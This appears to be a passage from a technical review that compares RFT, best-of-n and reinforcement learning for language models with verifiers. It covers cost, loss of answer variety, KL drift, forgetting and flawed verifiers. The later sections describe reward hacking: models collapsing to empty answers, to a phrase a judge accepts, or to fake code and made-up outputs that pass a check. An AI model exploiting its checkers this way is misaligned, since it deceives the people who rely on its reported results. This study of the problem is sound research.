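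Comparisons of training time depend on what researchers count. On the mixed prompts, the selected RFT configuration took 7 GPU-hours to train and GRPO took 27, but RFT's figure excludes the time spent sampling answers beforehand, while GRPO's includes sampling. The other eight RFT configurations took another 22 GPU-hours. On the easy prompts, RFT took 21 GPU-hours to GRPO's 16 because it made eight passes over a large set of correct answers. Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO in one setting, but both took about a day.

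### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The main results show no simple ranking. The scores in the table are percentages and are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Task and model | Source of passing answers | Filtered training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry | Counting, Qwen3-4B, mixed prompts | Starting model, one draw | 69.6 | 78.8 (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry | Counting, Qwen3-4B, curated prompts | Latest model, three rounds | 70.1 | 77.8 (GRPO) |
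| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Current model | 52.3 (RAFT), 56.1 (RAFT++) | 56.3 (GRPO) |
| Samineni and colleagues | Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Current model | 44.0 | 37.7 (GRPO) |
| Samineni and colleagues | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Current model | 53.6 | 71.4 (GRPO) |
| Carrino and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | New draw for each batch | 36.0 | 37.3 (GRPO) |
| Xu and Fang | AIME 2025, Qwen mathematics model, 7B | Current model | 36.7 | 30.0 (GRPO) |
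| Havrilla and colleagues | GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | Latest model, two rounds | 48 | 44 (PPO) |

HexIt is missing from the table because its small test did not include full expert iteration.

A fair comparison gives every method the same starting model, prompts, verifier, answer length, tuning budget and test-time decoding method. It also needs several training runs and a test set large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The reported compute should include sampling, checking, weight updates and unsuccessful configurations.

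To find out why one method gives higher accuracy, researchers also need to change one feature at a time. A useful experiment would have four runs, training on passes alone or on both passes and failures, with samples either drawn once or redrawn during training, while keeping the total weight of every prompt the same. This would separate the effect of failures from the effect of fresh samples. Repeating the runs with 100 prompts and with 10,000 would show how much the size of the training set matters.

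The comparison should also include best-of-n and count the extra samples it draws for each query. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model passed at least once in eight draws on 80% of the first 100 test problems. Best-of-8 with the same verifier would therefore have done about as well as one sampled answer from the best GRPO model, which passed 77% of the time on the full test. GRPO used 19,200 samples in training, and best-of-8, with seven extra draws per query, would use that many over about 2,700 queries. Counting GRPO's weight updates, or letting best-of-8 stop at the first pass, would raise this break-even number. The comparison applies only if the user can check answers at the time of use, and a trained model can also be given eight draws. Researchers should therefore state how many queries they expect and compare methods at the same number of draws per query.

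## What do the methods cost in variety and in drift?

Training that raises a model's accuracy can also reduce the variety of its answers, so that extra attempts help less, and can move it far enough from the reference model to lose abilities that the verifier doesn't test. Best-of-n has neither problem, because it doesn't change the weights and, by breaking ties at random, keeps the relative probabilities of the passing answers. Policy gradients without a KL penalty often reduce variety. How much a trained model forgets seems to depend mostly on whether the model generated its own training answers. This favors RFT, which trains on the model's own answers, but researchers have tested RFT very little for forgetting.

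### How a policy gradient narrows the answers

As noted earlier, without a KL penalty the objective gives no reason to keep more than one correct answer. It gives no reason to drop any either, so something else must cause the narrowing. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace it to the way GRPO samples. In their simplified model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and one training step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to how often that answer appeared in the group. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of π₁/π₂ is

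η · A · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the step size, A is the advantage of a passing answer and K is the group size. The more common answer pulls ahead, and it does so faster as the gap widens. The same effect turned a ratio of 9 to 1 into about 240 to 1 in the earlier example with two correct answers.

Chance can start the process even when the answers are equally probable at first. Two such answers often appear unequally often in a group of eight, and the next update favours the one that appeared more. Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy with three correct, initially equally probable outputs, and GRPO concentrated on an arbitrary one of them. Rare answers then have little chance to recover, because an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight. In a real network, training on other prompts could still bring it back, which the simplified model rules out.

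### The 27-sequence experiment

A KL penalty should prevent this narrowing, since the KL-regularised optimum keeps all passing answers in their original proportions. Dymetman tested whether it does so when the model cannot represent that optimum. The test used the three-symbol example described earlier, where the model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. There are only 27 possible sequences, nine of which pass, so Dymetman could calculate every gradient exactly, without sampling noise.

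The table shows the results of training at different values of β. Entropy, the average negative log probability of a sequence, measures variety and is zero for a model that always writes the same thing. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0.

| β | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
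| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β falls, the target gets closer to the filtered model, but the trained model ends up further from it. At small β, the trained model's total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, while the best policy that Dymetman found within the same restricted class is 0.37 away. That policy must pass at least 63% of the time, because the distance can't be smaller than the probability of failing. Repeating the experiment with eight random starting models gave the same pattern.

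Dymetman attributes the collapse to the restricted model class, but this explains only part of it. The restricted model can pass every time and still write three different sequences, by choosing the first symbol at random and copying it twice. The reported figures allow a comparison. The reference model passes 35% of the time, and the filtered model gives 51% of its probability to these three sequences and about a third to 000 alone. The KL divergences from the reference model are then:

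- three sequences, in the reference model's proportions: log( 1/(0.35 × 0.51) ) ≈ 1.72 nats
- 000 alone: log( 1/(0.35 × 0.33) ) ≈ 2.16 nats

Both policies always pass, so the one with three sequences has the higher regularised score for every positive β. At β = 0.1 it scores 0.83, against 0.78 for the single sequence. Gradient ascent found a policy close to the three-sequence one at β = 0.2, but not at β = 0.1 or below. The restricted class therefore accounts for losing six of the nine passing sequences, and poor optimisation accounts for losing two more.

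Optimisation alone can also cause collapse. Dymetman reports that an unrestricted model, which can represent the filtered model exactly, still collapses at small β if training starts from the reference model. The gradient towards a higher pass rate is so steep at first that it leads the model to a narrow solution. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually during training.

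### What pass@k can and cannot detect

Researchers usually check for lost variety by seeing whether pass@k has fallen, which is an indirect measure. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the tested model's pass rate, so a model that always writes the same correct solution has a pass@k of 100%. Narrowing lowers pass@k only on prompts where the model converges on an approach that fails.

Neither the exact KL-regularised optimum nor best-of-n ever lowers the pass rate on any prompt, so if a trained model's pass@k falls below the reference model's, the cause must be imperfect training or poor generalisation to new prompts. Suppose a reference model passes half of the prompts 30% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.2%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 70%.

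Yue and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to this pattern. According to Kruszewski and colleagues, that work and several related studies found that, given enough attempts, reference models can already produce the solutions that reinforcement learning appears to discover, and that trained models often benefit less from extra attempts. In some cases the trained model's pass@k fell below the reference model's.

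### From forward to reverse KL on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues asked whether the choice of divergence could prevent the loss. They trained the Lean model described earlier on 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others, sampling 256 proofs of each. Their method trains the model, π, toward the filtered model, π₊, and a parameter α sets the measure of distance between them. At α = 0 it is the forward KL, KL(π₊‖π), and as α approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL.

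In practice, α controls how much extra weight a neglected proof receives. Before the method subtracts a baseline and caps large values, a passing proof has a weight of

( π₊(y)/π(y) )^(1−α)

If the current model writes a proof a tenth as often as the filtered model would, that proof's weight is 10 at α = 0, about 3.2 at α = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at α = 0.999. At that last value, all passing proofs count nearly equally, as in REINFORCE.

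They also prove an identity that shows what each setting rewards. For a model with pass rate μ, the distance is

D_α(π, π₊) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1−α)) + μ^α · D_α(π conditioned on passing, π₊)

The first term measures failures, and the second measures how much the model's mix of passing answers differs from the filtered model's. At α = 0.999, the first term is about 10 for a model that fails 1% of the time, while the second is only 0.7 for a model that has lost half of its passing answers. At α = 0, the first term is just 0.01 for the same failure rate, and the second is infinite for a model that has completely lost even one passing answer.

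The table gives results for the reference model, every baseline and selected α values. ReMax, RLOO and GPG are other policy-gradient methods. The last column measures the variety of lemmas in the proofs, again as an entropy.

| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
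| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 2.45 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
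| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 2.69 |

With 256 attempts per theorem, GRPO without a penalty proved 162 of the 200 theorems at least once, 11 fewer than the reference model, which overtook it at about 16 attempts. Training made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but some of the hard ones went from rarely solved to never solved. The model may still be able to prove these occasionally, since no pass in 256 attempts is compatible with a pass rate of up to about 1%. On one theorem examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

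Higher accuracy does not seem to require a loss of coverage. At α = 0.96, the model gained 14 points in pass@1 and solved only one theorem fewer than the reference model. That setting was probably lucky, since pass@256 was 84.5% at α = 0.95 and 81.5% at α = 0.97. With swings of this size, the forward KL's lead of three theorems over the reference model could easily be chance too. The broader pattern is more reliable, because the methods with the highest pass@1 all have lower pass@256 than those in the upper half of the table.

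The KL penalty protected coverage too, but it lowered GRPO's pass@1 by nine points. The penalized objective can't explain this drop, because at β = 0.1 its exact optimum would pass almost every time on any theorem that the reference model can prove with reasonable frequency. The penalty must have slowed training or limited how much of the learning carried over to new theorems.

Kruszewski and colleagues did not train an RFT model. The closest substitute is α = 0, which has the same target but draws fresh proofs throughout training. RFT learns from a fixed set of proofs and can memorise them, so the 88.0% figure may overstate how well RFT would do. The evidence also covers only one model and one task, and the baselines did not all use the same settings. For example, training on pass@k used half GRPO's learning rate.

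### Coverage in the counting experiment

In the comparison on counting problems described earlier, Chaudhry measured coverage for both RFT and GRPO. The pass@8 and pass@64 figures come from 64 samples for each of the first 100 test problems, and single-sample accuracy comes from all 300. Ranges cover the results from the three sets of training prompts.

| Model | One sampled answer (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
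|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 42.5 | 80.3 | 98.0 |
| RFT | 51.2–54.4 | 83.0–84.9 | 94.0–96.3 |
| Iterated RFT | 58.5 | 85.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO | 70.1–77.1 | 87.4–92.7 | 95.7–96.7 |

None of the trained models had a higher pass@64 than the reference model, but GRPO fell short by only one or two problems out of 100, a gap Chaudhry considers within the test's uncertainty. At eight attempts, GRPO was still well ahead. These October 2026 results are therefore evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always causes a large loss of coverage. They provide little evidence about hard problems, though, because the reference model had almost reached the maximum score.

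RFT did no better than GRPO at 64 attempts, even though its target keeps all passing answers in their original relative proportions. The target alone is therefore not enough to judge a method. RFT's training data contained few answers to hard prompts, and a network that has seen only a few answers to a prompt can't learn the full range of correct ones. A model rewarded only for giving an answer in the right format also scored 94.0%, so a drop of a few points can occur without selection for correctness.

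Training on failed answers may help preserve variety. Chaudhry describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that tested the two parts of the reinforcement-learning signal separately. Training that only raised the probability of correct answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k, while training that only lowered the probability of incorrect answers often matched GRPO. The difference is surprising at first because the two updates have the same average direction on fresh samples.

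The likely explanation is the noise around that average. If a model trains on its passes, the answer that happens to appear most often in a batch gets the largest boost, so chance favors one of several equally good answers. If it trains only on its failures, the update doesn't depend on which passes it drew, so in the simplified model with separate scores, two equally probable correct answers stay equally probable. This explanation would also fit the experiment by Xiong and colleagues in the previous section, where a model trained on passes alone improved quickly and then stalled as its answers became less varied.

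### Making correct answers equally likely

Lochab and colleagues propose a more direct remedy: they add a penalty to GRPO that shifts weight from common correct answers to rare ones, aiming to make all correct answers equally probable. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks, they report better pass@k with similar pass@1. The largest gain was 10 percentage points in pass@64 on the AIME 2024 competition, or about three of its 30 problems. The variety of equations in correct solutions rose by up to 45%.

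They argue that equal probabilities are more robust. If a change in conditions rules out a limited number of correct answers, and nobody knows which, an even spread keeps the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. The argument works better for strategies than for texts, because a correct solution has a great many clumsy rewordings, and a model that gave each of them the same probability would rarely write a good one. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of collapse by treating each "answer" as a cluster of texts that share a line of reasoning.

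Making the correct answers equally likely also requires more drift. In the example with two correct answers of probability 0.09 and 0.01, the KL divergence from the reference model is 2.30 nats for the filtered model and 2.81 nats for the equal split. The filtered model is the better target if the reference model's preferences among correct answers are worth keeping, and the equal split is better if they are arbitrary.

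### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same KL scale

A model that loses variety drifts further from the reference model than necessary. If it always passes but keeps only a fraction f of the passing answers, measured by their probability under the reference model, its divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is log(1/p) + log(1/f), where p is the reference model's pass rate. Keeping a tenth of the passing answers adds 2.3 nats. But a model with little variety can still be close to the reference model. The proof that GRPO wrote 16 times was already highly probable under the reference model. If the reference model writes some proof 5% of the time, a model that always writes it is 3.0 nats away.

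In the early comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Gao and colleagues (2022), described above, reinforcement learning had a higher KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward. Both studies used learned reward models, so their figures do not carry over directly to pass/fail verifiers. The direction of the result matches the theory, since best-of-n is at or near the lowest possible divergence for its reward on a single prompt.

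Reinforcement learning can increase KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward, such as small shifts in style that add up over a long text. If training shifts the model's word choices by 0.01 nats per token, its KL divergence from the reference model over a 1,000-token answer is 10 nats. A model that starts with a pass rate of 0.1 needs a divergence of only 2.3 nats to pass every time.

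Both studies also used the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which overstates the divergence of best-of-n and so makes it look less efficient than it is. With a pass/fail verifier, this error can reverse a comparison. At p = 0.1, best-of-64 passes 99.9% of the time with a true divergence of 2.29 nats, but the formula gives 3.17. A reinforcement-learning policy with the same pass rate and a divergence of 2.8 nats would then appear more efficient than best-of-n, although it has drifted about half a nat further.

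The same error can hide a loss of variety. On a prompt with a pass rate of one half, the formula gives best-of-16 a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, when the actual value is 0.69. A trained model that always passed but had lost two-thirds of its passing answers would have a divergence of 1.79 nats, so it would look slightly more efficient than best-of-16. Using the exact formula avoids both mistakes.

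### How much the models forgot

KL divergence on the training task matters mainly if it predicts worse performance on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with GRPO, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and dozens more by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They tested the language models on benchmarks of general abilities such as common sense, factual knowledge and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

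With GRPO, scores on the old tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more on the old ones, especially when the new task was mathematics. On the science task, supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The divergence that predicted forgetting was KL(π_ref‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. In the toy problem with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with other measures, using the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explained:

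| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 96% |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Changes in weights | 34–58% |
| Changes in internal activations | 52–55% |

The divergence used in the RL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), was therefore almost as good a predictor. The paper attributes the weaker fit for language models, 71%, partly to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

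KL(π_ref‖π) also has a drawback as a measure of unnecessary drift, because it rises steeply with accuracy. In the running example, raising the pass rate from 10% to 99% requires a divergence of at least 3.8 nats, and raising it to 99.9% requires at least 5.9, even if the model keeps all its variety. Comparing methods by this measure is therefore fair only when they have equal accuracy on the new task.

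### Why training on the model's own answers forgot less

GRPO is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on answers the current model has just written. The supervised runs used answers from other models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. GRPO also learns from failed answers, so either difference could explain why it forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues cite Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed the reduced forgetting to learning from failed answers.

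They separated the two explanations on the science task with four methods:

| | Passing answers only | Passing and failing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives each passing answer a weight of 1 and each failing answer a weight of 0. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. At the same accuracy, the two methods in the top row caused less forgetting and had much smaller KL divergences than the two in the bottom row, which resembled each other. On this one task, the source of the answers affected forgetting, while learning from failures made little difference to it.

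Answers from another model can cause so much drift because per-token differences add up over a long answer. Suppose another model's correct answers differ from the reference model's by an average of 0.3 nats per token. For 1,000-token answers, a model that imitated them perfectly would be 300 nats from the reference model. The filtered model, which also always passes, is only 2.3 nats away when the pass rate is 0.1.

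### Where RFT falls

RFT trains on a fixed set of answers, as supervised fine-tuning does, but the reference model generates those answers, as in on-policy training. The source of the answers should matter more for drift than the fact that the set is fixed, because the source determines the target.

The best evidence comes from the digit problem, in which the network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so each image had five correct labels. One supervised run labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. If the starting network spreads its correct answers evenly over the five labels, the KL divergence of this target from the starting network is log 5, or 1.61 nats, more than the minimum for a distribution that is always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the least forgetting with "oracle" labels, which were drawn from the always-correct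 distribution closest to the starting network.

The oracle distribution is the filtered model. Among distributions q that are always correct, the filtered model minimises KL(q‖π_ref). The paper's written definition minimises KL(π_ref‖q), which is infinite for every such q, but the filtered model is still the solution in the limit as the required accuracy approaches 100% from below. Supervised training on oracle labels is therefore RFT with a perfect supply of samples, and in this experiment it retained more than reinforcement learning did. In another run, supervised training on labels from a GRPO-trained network matched GRPO's balance of learning and forgetting, which again suggests that the target matters more than the algorithm.

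For language models the evidence is less direct. 1–0 REINFORCE is RFT with new samples at every step, and it behaved like GRPO. The more often expert iteration samples new answers, the closer it comes to 1–0 REINFORCE. But developers usually run RFT by training a model for several epochs on a fixed set of its own answers, and the four-way comparison did not include a model trained this way.

Memorisation is the main reason such a model might drift further. As in the earlier example with ten stored answers, a network that memorises its training set can end up much further from the reference model than the filtered model. The risk should be greatest on hard prompts because they yield few passing answers. In Chaudhry's mixed set, RFT trained for four epochs on an average of about 18 answers per hard prompt and about 112 per easy or medium prompt.

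Chaudhry did not measure KL but tested the trained models on 500 GSM8K problems, which were not part of their training. The reference model scored 88.0%, the RFT models 90.9% to 91.9% and the GRPO models 92.7% to 93.3%. RFT caused no visible forgetting there, but school mathematics is too close to the training task for this to be a strong test. As described earlier, Singh and colleagues found a clearer sign of lost abilities when expert iteration did much worse on other tasks without a restart from the original model in each round. The runs with and without restarts both trained on the model's own passing answers, so training on such answers does not protect a model from forgetting if training errors build up over several rounds.

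## What happens when the verifier passes wrong answers?

The formulas above describe the probability of passing, whether or not the passing answers are correct. If a verifier sometimes passes wrong answers, best-of-n and exact filtering keep the reference model's ratio of correct to wrongly passed answers, and drawing more samples for a single prompt can't improve it. Reinforcement learning can shift the ratio either way, and in the worst experiments almost every answer became a wrong one that passed. With a learned, graded reward, best-of-n can also favor wrong answers, because a larger n selects more strongly for answers whose scores are mistakenly high.

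### Accuracy among the passing answers

Let c be the probability that one answer from the reference model is correct. The verifier has two error rates: f is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then

p = c·(1−m) + (1−c)·f

and the accuracy among passing answers is

a = c·(1−m) / p

Suppose that 10% of answers are correct, all correct answers pass, and 5% of wrong ones pass. Then the pass rate is p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the fraction of passing answers that are correct is a = 0.1/0.145, or about 69%.

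Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same constant, so the ratio of correct to wrongly passed answers stays at 0.1 to 0.045 for every n:

| n | Correct (%) | Wrong but passes (%) | Fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 32.1 | 14.4 | 53.4 |
| 16 | 63.3 | 28.5 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 69.0 | 31.0 | under 0.1 |

Drawing more samples gives the user a correct answer more often, but it also raises the chance of a wrong answer that passes the verifier, from 4.5% to 31%.

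A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1−m)/f, which is 20 here. Accuracy among passes also depends on the prompt. With the same verifier, it is 95% on a prompt where half of the answers are correct, and 17% where 1% are. False rejections reduce accuracy less than false passes do. If the verifier also rejected a fifth of the correct answers, accuracy among passes would fall from 69% to 64%.

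Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and find that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. At these rates, if a model is right 10% of the time, all the answers the checker passes would be correct, compared with 22% of those the judge passes.

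### More draws across many prompts

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites determined which programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no number of draws would let them match it.

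The weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. This follows from the formula even if f is the same for every model, because a falls as c falls. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so their f is higher. The two findings are compatible. If c rises from 10% to 50% while f doubles from 5% to 10%, accuracy among passes still rises from 69% to 91%.

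Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among the passes grew with the number of attempts. This can happen across a set of prompts but not on a single one, because easy prompts pass early and the later passes come mostly from hard ones. If half the prompts have c = 0.5 and half have c = 0.01, with the same verifier as before, 87% of the passing answers are correct with one draw but only 56% with 64 draws.

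Whether to keep drawing then depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and assigned 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they subtracted nothing for sampling. In the two-prompt example, the best number is two, and with five or more draws the user would do better not to use the model at all. The loss comes entirely from the hard prompts, so a user who could recognise them should stop drawing on those and keep drawing on the easy ones.

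The same arithmetic applies to RFT. Capping the number of passing answers kept per prompt gives hard prompts more weight, which is useful with a perfect verifier. In the two-prompt example, though, keeping at most four passing answers from 100 draws lowers the accuracy of the training data from 87% to about 56%.

### What training does to the ratio

If the verifier makes the same mistakes every time, the correct and wrong answers it passes all earn a reward of 1. The KL-regularised optimum therefore keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model, whatever the KL coefficient β. Without the KL penalty, a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns the maximum reward if that answer passes.

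Whether a policy gradient raises or lowers accuracy among passing answers depends on how probability is spread across them. In the simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score, consider a case with ten correct solutions at 1% each, one wrong answer that passes at 4.5%, and one failing answer. Gradient ascent on the pass rate favours the most common passing answer, which here is the wrong one. By the time the model passes 99% of the time, accuracy among passes has dropped from 69% to 18%. With one correct solution at 10% and ten wrong answers that pass at 0.45% each, accuracy rises from 69% to 98% instead. A single wrong answer that passes often is therefore more dangerous than several rarer ones with the same total probability.

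A KL penalty prevents the shift if training reaches the regularised optimum, which requires a model flexible enough to represent it and a penalty strong enough to affect training. In the first example, the trained model is 0.54 nats further from the reference model than the optimum with the same pass rate. That lowers its objective by 0.054 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.0005 at β = 0.001, a difference that training noise could easily hide. The penalty must also be measured from the original model. If developers keep replacing the reference with the latest model, the penalty preserves whatever ratio training has already produced. Even if the penalty works perfectly, accuracy among passing answers stays at 69%.

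If the verifier errs independently on every check, instead of making fixed errors, a correct answer gets an average reward of 1−m and a wrong one gets f, so the reward distinguishes them. The RL optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp((1−m−f)/β), so with a small β it is almost always correct. Best-of-n checks each answer only once, so its accuracy stays at 69%. Each exact round of RFT multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20, which raises accuracy to 69% after one round and 98% after two. With fixed errors, the second round would not improve accuracy.

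Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Models differ in how many flipped rewards they tolerate, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Exact filtering keeps the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those that pass, but RFT in practice may not. Removing duplicates can reverse the ratio. If 100 draws contain ten copies of one correct solution and four different wrong answers that pass, removing duplicates leaves one correct answer and four wrong ones. Chance can also shift the ratio on individual prompts over several rounds. If a model learns each prompt separately and memorises ten of its own passing answers in every round, as in the earlier example, each prompt eventually keeps only correct answers or only wrong ones, and 31% of such prompts end up with wrong ones.

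A few bad examples in the training data might also teach a model a behaviour that later training amplifies. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers fine-tuned six models on solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the test program. Two of the six began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also learned to exploit it, though their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing. The experiment is therefore too small to show that the bad examples made exploitation more likely.

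### Experiments with imperfect tests and checkers

In the most careful study with naturally occurring errors, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong barely changed during training. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks using GRPO without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. In the runs with the original tests, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Those runs earned 8.4 points more reward than the others, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks.

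Longer, 800-step runs with two other small models also showed no growth in false passes, although for one of them the test could have missed a moderate rise. An audit found that about 48% of the false passes in the main experiment were real errors. Many of the others resulted from flaws in the larger test set or the task itself.

GRPO sometimes pushed the model towards wrong programs. In 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false pass, so false passes received all of the positive weight. This probably did not build up because the mistakes had little in common, so there was no single trick for the model to learn. For the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake.

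In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier passed wrong answers that were close to the right one, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from and training stalled.

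In two other runs, the verifier passed any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Starting a correct solution with "Certainly" does no harm, but to include "python", the model wrote imitation Python code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when few wrong answers passed at first.

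Real judges can have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report one training run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. With another judge, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. The danger seems to depend less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeat it across prompts.

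### Rare bad outputs

Best-of-n with a pass/fail verifier can't collapse in this way because, as derived earlier, it makes no answer more than min(n, 1/p) times as likely as under the reference model. If the verifier passes empty answers and the reference model gives one once in 10,000 samples, best-of-n with p = 0.145 returns one at most once in 1,450 queries. The limit does little to prevent wrong answers that are already common in the reference model.

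A limit on average KL divergence is much weaker. A model that gives the empty answer 10% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of 0.60 nats from the reference model, even though it has made empty answers 1,000 times as common. Best-of-16 has a larger divergence, 1.50 nats, but makes empty answers at most 6.3 times as common. Averaged over prompts, the divergence can be even smaller when the model's behavior changes completely on a few of them. A model that always gives the empty answer on 1% of prompts, and is unchanged on the rest, has an average divergence of 0.09 nats.

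### Learned rewards with graded scores

A pass/fail verifier limits the damage because it can't prefer one wrong answer to a correct one that also passes. A reward model that gives graded scores can. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

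n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, this is about 23 draws.

A model trained with a KL penalty can still produce mostly bad outputs, because the regularised optimum also gives more weight to higher-scoring outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a starting model that rarely gives bad outputs, which the reward model mistakenly scores above good ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad and scores one point higher than the good ones. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so 96% of its outputs are bad. The reward model would look accurate on samples from the starting model, since 99.9% of them are good outputs with the right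 score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how this limits best-of-n. They compare it with a target policy π\* and define *coverage*, C, as the average of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers from π\*. It is large when the target's answers are rare under the reference model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers, and R the largest possible reward. Once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

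R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term, the loss from over-selection, can grow with n. Best-of-n makes each answer at most n times as probable as under the starting model, so the mean squared error on the returned answers can be up to n times as large. For some reward models, the true loss does grow this way.

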